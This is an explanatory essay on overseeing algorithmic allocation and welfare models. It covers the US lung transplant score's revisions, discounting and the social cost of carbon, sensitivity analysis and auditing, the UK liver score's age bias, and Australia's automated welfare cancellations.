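Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, compared about 2,800 adult patients from the six and a half months before the change with a similar number from the same length of time after it. They adjusted for urgency, expected survival, height, sensitisation and hospital. The transplant rate for type O patients rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 47 per cent), from 40 to 52 per cent of the pre-change rate for comparable type A patients.

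Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the new scale had applied from the start. Type O patients would have received about 58 more transplants, and patients with types A and B about 58 fewer. Predicted deaths stayed at about 105, with roughly five fewer among type O patients and five more among the others. By these estimates, which the researchers call exploratory, the correction made the system fairer but did not reduce total deaths. Whether it was worth making is therefore mostly a question of values.

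The size of the original harm remains disputed. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that OPTN put the loss at about 35 type O transplants in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138 for the error as a whole. Lyden and colleagues estimate 58, but they work for the registry that made the simulation error. Transplant rates also still differ between blood types. Lyden and colleagues point out that the score was never designed to equalise them, since blood type can contribute at most 5 points and the two survival measures together can contribute 50.

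### A contested second revision

The 2026 weights were set very differently. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, documented a rise in organs allocated out of sequence, meaning outside the order of the ranked list. The rise correlated with the introduction of the lung score. OPTN's board reasoned that lungs were travelling too far and that too many hospitals appeared near the top of each list. On 20 November 2025 it voted, as an emergency measure, to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and reduce all the others in proportion.

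The specialists on the lung committee voted unanimously against changing the points, according to a committee summary from that month quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. The foundation has since joined the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation in campaigning against the new rules, which the society says lack evidence and bypassed the usual comment period. The weights took effect on 7 May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July (HRSA, 2026). They expire twelve months after taking effect unless the board adopts them permanently, amends them or replaces them.

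In 2023 a specialist committee corrected a measured disadvantage after a short consultation. In November 2025 the board overruled that committee based on a correlation. Both revisions were quick because the weights were visible, and opponents of the second could at least see which points had moved and who had lost them. But publishing the weights does not determine who should be able to change them or what evidence a change should require.

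OPTN's board decided in 2018 that other organs should also move to scores like this one, starting with lungs, but that plan has stalled. HRSA's *A Year in Review* states that the agency told OPTN to pause related policy development until it had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. Hearts still go to patients according to six urgency statuses. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a study in which a calculated risk score predicted deaths among waiting heart patients better than the six statuses did, but the score is still a research proposal.

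### What an outsider needs to reproduce a result

A useful test of publication is whether an outsider can take one person's details, apply the published rules and get the system's own result. For that, the agency has to publish:

- The formula, including every rating curve, rounding rule and tie-break. Anyone who knew only that blood type had a weight of 5 would not have realised that type O patients received 0.455 points.
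- The weights and all other parameters, to the precision that the software uses. OPTN calculates lung scores to four decimal places.
- The definition of each input, including units, which test result counts and what happens when a value is missing. The lung policy asks, for example, for the oxygen a patient needs at rest and the most recent bilirubin test.
- The version of the rules. The lung score has had three sets of numbers since March 2023.
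- The date on which each version took effect, and the date of the decision. A type O patient's blood type points rose elevenfold overnight on 27 September 2023.
- The reason for each value. Without it an outsider can repeat the calculation but cannot tell what evidence would justify a different number.

The lung score does well on this test because OPTN publishes the proposals, policy notices, a guide to calculating the score and a series of monitoring reports. Australia's health department, by comparison, released some of the aged care tool's calculation rules only in October 2026.

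Reproducing a patient's score does not fully explain who gets a lung. Hospitals can ask a review board for extra points if a score seems too low, and Lyden and colleagues note that type O patients used these exceptions disproportionately. Hospitals can also decline an offer, and some lungs are allocated out of sequence. An outsider checking the whole system would need records of the exceptions, the declined offers and the out-of-sequence allocations.

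Reproducing the formula's results would not have exposed the blood type error either, because the formula followed the policy exactly. The fault was in the simulation used to justify one of the formula's parameters. The published reasons for a parameter's value should therefore include the code and data behind them, as far as patient privacy allows.

### Stated weights and actual influence

A published weight can mislead people about how much an attribute matters. The 2023 correction left the weight on blood type at 5 but changed the rating scale, which had kept type O patients from receiving more than 0.455 of the 5 points.

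An input's influence also depends on how much people differ on it. Survival before and after transplant each had a weight of 25, nominally a quarter of the score. In Lyden and colleagues' data, the median patient in the earlier period could expect to live 329 of the next 365 days without a transplant, which earned only 0.39 points for urgency. Half of all patients were therefore within 0.4 points of each other on urgency, although the most urgent patient received about 24 points. Points for post-transplant survival varied more evenly, from about 12 to about 24. Post-transplant survival usually mattered more than urgency among patients who were not in immediate danger, but urgency could outweigh almost everything else for a patient with days to live.

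Correlated inputs also make it harder to tell from the weights how much each input matters. Suppose urgency and benefit each have a weight of 0.5, and patients who score 0.1 higher on urgency typically score 0.08 lower on benefit, because very sick people recover less well. The higher urgency adds 0.05 to the total and the lower benefit removes 0.04, so sicker patients gain only 0.01. But if a model also gives points for time in hospital, urgency in effect counts twice, because sicker patients stay longer.

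Officials described the 2026 revision as an increase in the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent, but they also replaced the distance scales. Under the old formulas, a patient at a hospital 400 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.25 points more than one at 1,000 miles. Under the new formula the gap is 9 points, so this difference in distance counts about seven times as much, although the weight rose only by half. If the nearer patient can expect to survive the whole year without a transplant and the two are otherwise equal, the more distant patient now ranks higher only if their own expected survival is below about 102 days. The old threshold was about 275 days. Anyone can calculate these effects from the published formulas, but not from the headline weights alone, because those don't reflect the change in distance scales.

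Changing one part of a score can also affect groups that the change was not aimed at. Lyden and colleagues found that height made less difference to a patient's chances after the blood type correction. Patients at the 75th percentile of height had received transplants at 1.65 times the rate of those at the 25th percentile, and this fell to 1.42 times after the correction. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University argue that the score should consider blood type and height in combination. Their alternative estimates the supply of suitable organs for each patient from both together, according to MLO (2024), a laboratory trade magazine. Because the score's structure was public, the researchers could challenge its assumption that the two factors can be treated separately.

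A large neural network has no comparable parameter for overseers to adjust. If an agency published the network's millions of weights along with the code, outsiders with the same inputs could reproduce every result, but no single weight stands for urgency or benefit. Each weight multiplies an intermediate quantity that may mix many inputs, and its size means little by itself. In a common type of network, engineers can double everything that feeds into a unit, halve the weights leading out of it, and get exactly the same outputs. An overseer who wanted urgency to count for more would have to retrain the network with a different objective or different examples and then measure what else had changed.

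Designers can avoid part of this problem by limiting what the complex model does. A network could estimate how long each patient will survive, and a short published formula could then combine that estimate with the other considerations. Overseers would keep control of the value parameters, and they could compare the network's estimates with how long patients survived, even if nobody could follow how it reached them. The arrangement fails if the network's estimates contain value judgements, as they might if designers trained it to imitate past allocation decisions.

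### Experiments on visible internals

Seeing how a model works does not necessarily help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone received the same predictions, but some participants saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Some could see how the model weighted its inputs, while others saw only a black box.

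Participants who saw the internals of the two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's internals were also worse at detecting and correcting its large mistakes. The model made these mistakes on apartments with unusual features, which it priced far too high. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded people and distracted them from those features.

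The participants were lay people pricing apartments in a short online task, with no training as overseers. A transplant committee has months to work, expert staff and a reason to care about the answer. So the experiments are better evidence about a caseworker who sees a score breakdown on a screen than about a committee that sets the weights. If overload is the cause, they suggest that a warning about unusual inputs might be more useful to caseworkers than a full list of weights.

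### Gaming, secrecy and false confidence

When a formula is public, people can see which answers raise a score. The lung score gives 18.89 points (20 before May 2026) to anyone who joined the waiting list before turning 18. Patients keep these points after they turn 18, so a hospital has a reason to list a seventeen-year-old early. The committee knew that the timing of a referral could matter, but it kept the rule because fewer than ten adolescents were on the list in October 2021, and chose to watch for changes in listing practice.

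The risk that people will game published parameters depends on the inputs. Blood type and height are hard to fake, and OPTN checks a sample of hospital records against the data that hospitals enter. Judgements of how well a patient functions in daily life are easier to exaggerate. Fraud models are more vulnerable still because someone who knows the triggers can avoid them, and the British government keeps the criteria of one such model confidential. An agency that does this can still publish error rates and show the full criteria to an auditor. Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because a hospital or adviser who sees hundreds of results can often infer the rules, while a person with one application cannot.

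Companies object that publishing the parameters would give their work to competitors. This objection has some merit when a vendor paid to develop a prediction method. It is weaker for the weight on urgency or the points given to children, because those are public policy decisions even if the company sets them. A public body can require disclosure of such parameters in the contract, though it may have to pay more or attract fewer bidders. If it only requires the company to show them to an auditor in confidence, someone outside the company can check the model, but the people affected still cannot contest the numbers used in their cases.

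The false-confidence objection is harder to answer. OPTN consulted on the lung score for more than two years and published its analyses as it went, but this did not prevent the mistake about type O patients. Some commenters on the draft even wanted height and sensitisation to count more than blood type. Readers could see the points for each group, but those points looked sufficient in the simulation.

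Publishing the parameters was much more useful once the transplant counts had revealed a problem. Within six weeks of the monitoring report, the committee traced the problem to four numbers in a policy table, compared replacements and put one out for comment. It had those counts only because it had decided two years earlier to track transplants by blood type. An agency that publishes every parameter but does not count results by group may not know which parameter to change.

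## Testing which assumptions drive the result

Outcome counts reveal a fault only after it has affected people. Overseers can look for faults earlier by changing a model's assumptions and recording which changes alter the decision. They have to test a wide range of assumptions, because a figure that seems technical may depend on value judgments, and some of the most important assumptions do not appear in any list of weights.

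### How much a poorer person's gain counts

A welfare model has to combine effects on people in very different circumstances. Economists often do this with a social welfare function, a formula that converts each person's situation into a number and adds up the numbers. In one common version, a person with income *c* contributes *c*^(1-η)/(1-η), or ln *c* when η is 1. The parameter η (eta), called inequality aversion, sets how quickly extra income loses value as a person gets richer. If one person has twice the income of another, an extra dollar for the richer person counts 1/2^η as much as an extra dollar for the poorer one. The two dollars count equally when η is 0, but the richer person's dollar counts half as much when η is 1 and a quarter as much when η is 2.

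Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes. Programme X raises an income of 10,000 by 1,000, and programme Y raises an income of 20,000 by 1,800.

| η | Welfare gain from X | Welfare gain from Y | Better programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,800 | Y |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.5 | Y |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.086 | X |

The unit changes with η, so values can be compared only within a row. The ranking flips when η is about 0.85. An analyst who reports only that Y does more for welfare has therefore assumed a lower η, and a minister who reads the report may not realise there was a choice.

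The two income gains are empirical parameters, and better data on them could also change the ranking. At an η of 1, for example, Y would tie if it raised the higher income by 2,000. But η is a value parameter. Economists sometimes infer it from tax systems or from how people behave towards risk, but evidence of what past governments and individuals chose doesn't establish that they chose well.

### How much the future counts

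Welfare models also have to compare effects at different times. Many use the Ramsey rule, *r* = ρ + η*g*, to set the yearly discount rate *r*. The parameter ρ (rho) discounts well-being merely because it comes later. The growth rate *g* is an estimate of how fast people are getting richer. As before, η accounts for extra income being worth less to richer people, so if people in the future are richer, an extra unit of income counts for less when it goes to them.

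Two well-known analyses of climate change used very different values. The Stern Review, which the British government published in 2006, used a ρ of 0.1 per cent, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3 per cent, for a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. The Yale economist William Nordhaus used a ρ of about 1.5 per cent, an η of about 2 and growth of about 2 per cent, for a rate of 5.5 per cent. With continuous discounting, 100 units a century away are worth 100 × e^(-100*r*) today. That is about 25 at Stern's rate and 0.4 at Nordhaus's, a sixtyfold difference. Nordhaus wanted the rate to match the returns that people earn on investments. Stern argued on ethical grounds that being born later does not make a person's welfare less important.

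Using a single η both to compare rich and poor people and to discount the future can have unintended effects. Raising η from 1 to 2 gives poor people today more weight relative to rich people, but with growth of 2 per cent it also adds two percentage points to the discount rate. An official who raised η to help the poor would therefore also reduce the weight the model gives to harm from pollution a century from now.

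### The social cost of carbon

These choices affect regulation through the social cost of carbon, the estimated monetary damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies have used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. Economists produce them with an integrated assessment model, which converts emissions into warming, warming into economic losses, and each future year's losses into a present value. An agency can then compare the damage a regulation would avoid with the regulation's cost.

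The official US social cost of carbon has ranged from $42 to $190 a ton, according to The Daily Climate's *Trump White House tells agencies to ignore climate costs when writing rules*. Better science explains part of the range, but parameters that reflect value judgments also matter a great deal. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the damage from a ton emitted in 2020 at $120, $190 or $340, depending on whether it used a discount rate of 2.5, 2 or 1.5 per cent. Another value judgment is whose losses to count. According to *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, guidance from 2003 directed agencies to count only domestic costs and benefits and to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. Damage of 100 units a century from now is worth about 5 units today at 3 per cent and 0.09 at 7 per cent.

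Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that integrated assessment models are close to useless for setting policy. Modellers can choose ρ and η quite freely, and their choice can change the result enormously. Little theory or data supports the equations that convert warming into economic loss at high temperatures. Modellers can also learn almost nothing from the models about the chance of a catastrophe, which could account for most of the cost. In Pindyck's view, a precise figure from such a model gives a false impression of knowledge. He suggested relying more openly on expert judgement about the worst outcomes, and did not conclude that emissions are harmless.

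John Weyant, who has led comparisons of these models at Stanford University, replied in 2017 that they are mainly useful for working out what follows from stated assumptions and which assumptions matter. Defenders add that regulators need some figure, and that outsiders can criticise a documented model more easily than a panel's judgement. In replying this way, they concede much of Pindyck's case against any single number. Their defence is persuasive only if agencies publish results under other assumptions alongside the headline figure, because otherwise officials see a precise figure without the assumptions behind it.

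The US government has largely abandoned the social cost of carbon since May 2025. The White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) repeats the president's finding that the figure suffers from logical deficiencies, poor empirical science and politicisation. *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon* (Chemnick, 2025) reports that agencies must stop putting a monetary value on climate damage unless a statute plainly requires it. The White House expects such cases to be "few to none", according to the memo as quoted in Argus Media's *White House ends use of carbon cost* (2025). Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped to develop the measure, told Friedman of the New York Times that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

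An elected government is entitled to decide how much weight to give the future. But leaving climate damage out of a monetary total values it at zero, which is also a judgement, and few critics of the social cost of carbon would defend zero as an estimate. *Social Cost of Carbon*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, objects that the models are highly sensitive to their assumptions. This sensitivity is a reason to show a range, but does not by itself show whether the true figure is high or low. Other regulatory figures vary widely too. When the government repealed its climate standards for vehicles in February 2026, President Trump said this would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) found that the official analysis put the costs at anywhere from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than $1.4 trillion, so some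 of the government's own estimates show a net loss.

### Sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each uncertain input contributes to the spread of a model's results. The version that tests all the inputs together has four steps:

1. Choose the result to study, and a range or probability distribution for each uncertain input.
2. Draw a value for every input at once, run the model, and repeat this many times, often thousands.
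3. Calculate the variance of all the results, written Var(*Y*).
4. For each input *X_i*, find the average result at each of its values while the other inputs vary. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is the share due to that input alone: *S_i* = Var(E[*Y*|*X_i*])/Var(*Y*).

In the discounting example, suppose ρ, η and *g* can each take either Stern's value or Nordhaus's, independently and with equal probability. Each of the eight combinations gives a present value for 100 units a century away. The four combinations with a ρ of 0.1 per cent have an average present value of 11.3, and the four with a ρ of 1.5 per cent average 2.8. The variance of these two averages is 18.2 and the variance of all eight present values is 57.1, so ρ alone accounts for 18.2/57.1, or 32 per cent, of the variance.

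| Input | Kind of parameter | Share of variance alone | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ, discount on later well-being | Value | 32% | 50% |
| η, inequality aversion | Value | 35% | 50% |
| *g*, economic growth | Empirical | 13% | 21% |

The shares for each input alone add up to about 80 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent comes from interactions, which arise when the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the last column, each input's share includes every interaction involving it, so interactions are counted more than once and the column adds up to more than 100 per cent. With these ranges, even a perfect growth forecast would remove only about 13 per cent of the variance on average. The two value parameters account for most of the rest.

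Many analysts instead vary one input at a time around a central case. With Nordhaus's values as the central case, the present value is 0.4. Switching only ρ to Stern's value raises it to 1.7, switching only η raises it to 3.0, and switching only *g* raises it to 1.7. Adding these increases to 0.4 suggests that all three changes together would give about 5.5, but they give 25. The one-at-a-time test misses most of the difference because each change has a much larger effect when the others have already lowered the discount rate.

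The percentages depend on the ranges chosen in the first step. If an analyst allowed η to vary only between 1.4 and 1.6, it would appear to matter little, and a reader who saw only the final table might conclude that the model had settled the ethical question. An overseer should therefore ask who chose the ranges and why. The simple formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. If sicker patients usually benefit less from treatment, drawing urgency and benefit separately produces combinations that are rare among real patients.

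Variance may also be the wrong measure, because an allocation committee usually needs to know whether a different assumption would change who comes first. It should count how often the ranking changes as well as how much the scores do. The committee would also learn more from seeing the result under each value of η, and the value at which the ranking changes, than from an average across them. Each value represents an ethical position, and the average of two positions may be one that nobody holds. No true measure of welfare exists to show which η is correct.

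### Sensitivity auditing

A sensitivity analysis can test only the assumptions that someone has made variable. Andrea Saltelli developed a broader procedure called sensitivity auditing, and he and his colleagues set out its rules in *What Do I Make of Your Latinorum?* (2013).

An auditor following these rules asks who commissioned the model and whether they are using it to examine a decision or to justify one already made. The auditor also looks for unstated assumptions and for signs that the modellers understated the uncertainty of their inputs to keep the result precise. Saltelli also wants modellers to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, publish how the model works, and run a full sensitivity analysis. One of the rules is to check that the model addresses the right problem as well as that its calculations are correct. A model of home care might predict hours of care perfectly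 and still be the wrong model if the people affected mainly need company or a safer house.

A sensitivity analysis of the social cost of carbon would vary the discount rate. An auditor would also ask why the model counts only domestic damage, and whether a single sum of money can suitably represent deaths in another country. These questions have no numerical answer, and the quality of an audit is limited by the auditor's independence and knowledge of the subject. Opponents of a policy can also use the same questions to discredit any model they dislike, since every model leaves something out. An audit is useful for correction only if it shows that an omission could change the decision.

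### Britain's liver score

In Britain, for example, an omission changed decisions about donated livers. On 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering livers from brain-dead donors mainly to named patients nationwide. A computed Transplant Benefit Score ranks most adults on the waiting list. The earlier system offered livers by region, and doctors chose among their patients largely by how severe their disease was. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change should increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

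The score is the difference between how long a patient is predicted to live with the liver on offer and how long without a transplant. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the separate statistical models for survival on the waiting list and after a transplant. Both predictions count only the next five years. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not.

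Suppose a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 15 with. The younger patient gains 37 years and the older one 14. Over a five-year window, both would survive the full five years with a transplant, so the younger patient gains only 2 years and the older one gains 4, and the older patient gets the liver.

No adjustment of the weights on the two predictions would correct this. If survival with a transplant has weight *a* and survival without one has weight *b*, the younger patient scores 5*a* - 3*b* and the older patient 5*a* - *b*, so the older patient scores higher for every positive *b*. An analyst could vary both weights thousands of times, get the same ranking each time, and might take that as evidence that the model was sound. To change the ranking, the analyst would have to make the window much longer.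 At ten years the older patient still leads, by 9 years to 7, and the younger one moves ahead only when the window exceeds 17 years. The US lung score also stops counting survival after five years, although it gives separate points to patients who joined the list as children.

### The effect on younger patients

Researchers later applied the liver score to synthetic data and to data from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 had the same median disease severity, but the median score was 1,317 days for the older group and 706 for the younger. Predicted survival after a transplant hardly differed, at 1,599 and 1,573 days, because it was capped at about 1,826 days. Nearly all of the gap came from predicted survival without a transplant, which was 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger. Some older patients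 could score high enough for a likely offer before they were sick enough to qualify for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to become extremely ill before scoring that high.

Before the new scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average for a liver, around 40 days longer than patients over 60, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later put the gap at 156 days, roughly four times as large. Doctors could still help some younger patients by choosing them for livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because each transplant centre selects the recipients of those organs.

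A patient group warned officials in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger people gain and that young adults would have to compete directly with everyone else. Narayanan and colleagues could not find out why the developers kept the cap. They point out that public descriptions of the score emphasized its 28 inputs, although the outcome it predicts mattered more for fairness. Someone checking the inputs would have seen age and liver function, and might have looked for bias there.

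A Financial Times investigation made the problem widely known in November 2023. It reported on the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist. By changing an input and reading the new score, she could see how strongly age affected the result without needing to understand the statistical models.

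### The effect on patients with cancer

The score disadvantaged patients with liver cancer for a different reason. The developers used separate equations for patients with and without cancer, based on different groups of people. When researchers compared otherwise identical patients, the one with cancer had a longer predicted survival without a transplant, and therefore seemed to need the liver less. During the first three years, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score.

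*Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to The Lancet by Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), used the fault to argue for greater transparency. Each set of equations could look reasonable on its own, and the implausible result appeared only when someone put the same patient through both or simulated a whole waiting list. Defenders of the score replied in The Lancet that young people with cancer often have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may justify a lower priority for some patients, but it does not explain why adding cancer to a patient's record should lengthen their predicted life without treatment.

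The scheme's own monitoring led officials to correct the model. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that they replaced the score's parameter estimates and baseline survival curves on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, they set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the equations for patients without cancer. These changes altered numbers inside the model but kept the five-year window, so they did not address the disadvantage to younger patients.

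### Lives saved and years gained

NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme by saying it saves lives, and critics partly agree. Narayanan and colleagues say follow-up studies found fewer deaths than under the old system. They suspect the improvement came from a better measure of need, or from moving to a national list, because predicted survival after a transplant was nearly the same for everyone and so hardly affected the ranking. Mortality also became similar across age groups after the change.

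The long-term monitoring figures are less clear. Between 6 and 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the comparison cannot isolate the score's effect. The review found no significant change in survival one year after a transplant, but that is too early to show whether the scheme achieved its other aim of gaining more years of life, because the dispute is about survival beyond the fifth year.

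A longer window would not necessarily put the youngest patients first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, which followed survival well beyond five years, estimated a gain of 4.9 years for recipients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These figures do not support the twofold advantage that the British score gave older patients, but the benefit does not rise steadily with youth either. This method also has a time limit, so it may understate the gain for people who could live for decades.

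Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting longer-term data, constraining the score so that the ages of recipients match an agreed standard, or removing age as an input. Longer-term data would address the mismatch most directly, but they take years to collect. A constraint could work sooner, though somebody would have to decide the right mix of ages. Removing age is easy to explain, but it would discard information about who is likely to die while waiting.

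### The review of the scheme

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme after five years. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked it to have the calculation peer reviewed, reconsider the weight on age, and take quality of life into account. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often appears in young adults. Patients described years on the list when they were too ill to work or sleep. Such patients may face little immediate risk of death, so the score gives them low priority. Changing the five-year window would not make the score take their suffering into account.

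PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's reply of September 2025, reports that the review committee's draft recommended a simpler score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added. The draft also recommended that the score not use age unadjusted, that patients and doctors have a calculator, and that patients be able to appeal. A score based on need would no longer depend on a forecast of survival after the transplant. It would also change the values behind the system, because it would abandon the aim of giving each liver to the person who would gain the most years.

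The committee had finished its work by December 2025, and the scheme moved into what Manas (2025) calls the implementation phase in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 *Lancet* letter, leads this phase with Lisa Mumford. A new score will need new software and a way to move patients across from the old list. PSC Support notes that some earlier adjustments to the scheme, which its advisers had already agreed, had still not been made after more than five years.

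## Carrying a revision into the running system

A decision to change a model, such as the plan for a new British liver score, helps nobody until the change is made in the software that produces the results. A revision usually passes through seven stages between the discovery of a fault and its correction for everyone affected.

| Stage | What can fail | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to change | Nobody with authority acts on the evidence | The staff or auditors who reported the fault |
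| Legal text | The wording gives officials more or less choice than its authors intended | Lawyers who know how the software works |
| Written business rule | The rule leaves out a condition in the law | Caseworkers or lawyers who compare the two |
| Code or retrained model | A programmer misreads the rule, or the change alters other cases | Engineers and testers |
| Test on past cases | The expected results contain the same mistake as the rule | Someone outside the team who works from the law |
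| Release | Old letters, guidance or software stay in use | Helpline staff and the people affected |
| Repair of past decisions | The agency corrects new cases and leaves old ones alone | Ombudsmen and the people who lost out |

A business rule is an instruction exact enough to program, such as "if the person has no reasonable excuse, cancel the payment". Lawyers and programmers both rely on these rules, because lawyers seldom read code and programmers seldom read statutes. If a rule is wrong, the system will break the law even when both groups do their jobs correctly.

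### A discretion that never reached the software

This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which has penalised unemployed people since July 2018 for missing job interviews, appointments and similar obligations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, imposes the financial penalties. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), a review for DEWR, reports that about 641,000 people a month had such obligations in late 2024.

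Contracted employment services record a demerit when someone misses an obligation without a valid reason. After five demerits, a person enters a penalty zone if two reviews find them capable of meeting the requirements. The first failure there costs a week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, the person loses the payment altogether and must wait four weeks, then apply again.

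Until April 2022, the law required officials to cancel the payment if they found no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" cancel to "may" cancel, and from 8 April officials also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. The bill's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later that day.

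The software did not change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that the system cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded a failure without an excuse. Officials had no point at which to use the new discretion, and they did not consider using it. The Ombudsman's second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), counts 985 unlawful cancellations, affecting 964 people, before DEWR stopped them in July 2024.

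The mistake began before anyone would have written code. DEWR intended the amendment to support its existing practice, so it planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed its lawyers knew how the automated process worked, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. In April 2021, Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting on this and other points as "critically important". After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it understood Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman found no record of how Services Australia had reached that view. The bill went to Parliament a month later.

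Later checks relied on the same belief. DEWR tested whether the software followed the business rules, but could not show the Ombudsman that it had also compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a quality check designed to find decisions without legal support, but its staff believed the law supported automatic cancellation. The software could therefore pass these checks while cancelling payments unlawfully.

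### From the warning to the pause

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Ombudsman is unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations at the first warning, but says the department knew enough by March to do so. By waiting for more certainty, DEWR left people who already lived below the poverty line at risk of losing four weeks' income.

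Despite the pause, another 45 people lost payments automatically under a separate provision for those who fail to get back in touch with their employment service. DEWR also had to maintain the pause by hand. In February 2025, seven months after DEWR paused cancellations, Services Australia was still sending letters warning people that their payments might be cancelled. The Ombudsman points out that these letters may have caused needless distress. DEWR did not update its guidelines for employment services until about June.

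Deloitte's review also found that the system's logic did not match the law or the policy, and could not give assurance about the system's decisions. In October 2025 Deloitte apologised to the department for its final report. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced the report with a corrected version in February 2026. The finding that cancellations were unlawful does not depend on Deloitte's work, because the Ombudsman investigated the cancellations separately and DEWR accepted his recommendations. The department acknowledged that its legal, policy and operational checks were too fragmented for such a complex system.

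### Repairing decisions already made

Correcting a program fixes its future decisions but does nothing for the people it has already harmed. DEWR first wrote to those affected on 5 June 2025. By 1 December it had paid 604 of the 964 people a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445, or roughly four weeks of basic support.

DEWR paid only those who, in its judgement, would have kept their payment if an official had used the discretion properly. The others could send more information, and 54 did. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of a loan, had to make another claim. DEWR explained that the compensation scheme requires evidence of actual harm in each case. This is partly reasonable, since an official acting lawfully might also have cancelled some of the payments. But the software had skipped the step where an official would have asked about the person's circumstances, so the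 evidence often did not exist. The Ombudsman judged it unfair to make people reconstruct events from up to three years earlier because of the agencies' error. Of those affected, 46 per cent were First Nations people, who made up 16 per cent of employment services users.

DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the December recommendations that concerned the department. The department later changed its approach, and since October 2026 it has used its own records to find people who are probably eligible and invite them to claim. They can also claim for non-financial losses.

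The system is only partly back in use. After the first report, DEWR promised in its *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025) that reductions and cancellations would not resume until it could clearly show that the process complied with the law. Garbutt-Young, in *System that cancelled welfare payments taken offline*, reported in 2026 that the system would be offline for several months for a major upgrade. On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed suspensions for refusing work and cancellations for failing to reconnect within four weeks. The provision behind the 964 cases remains paused. Duggan, in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, says that it will return only once people make the decisions that require discretion, probably in early 2027, which would be almost five years after Parliament changed one word of the law.

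### Stopping a system with and without a fallback

England stopped its exam grading model much faster. The regulator released the calculated A-level grades on 13 August 2020, and on 17 August the government fell back on the grades schools had already submitted. The fault was easy to see because students across the country received their results on the same morning, and schools could compare each result with the grade they had submitted.

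Under the fallback, the share of A-level grades at A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to more than a third, and universities that had already filled places then had more qualified applicants. The fallback also did not cover some private candidates, who had no school that could grade them. Officials accepted these problems because the alternative was to keep results that few people trusted. A fallback can be worse than the system it replaces, but it must be ready, and somebody must know whom it leaves out.

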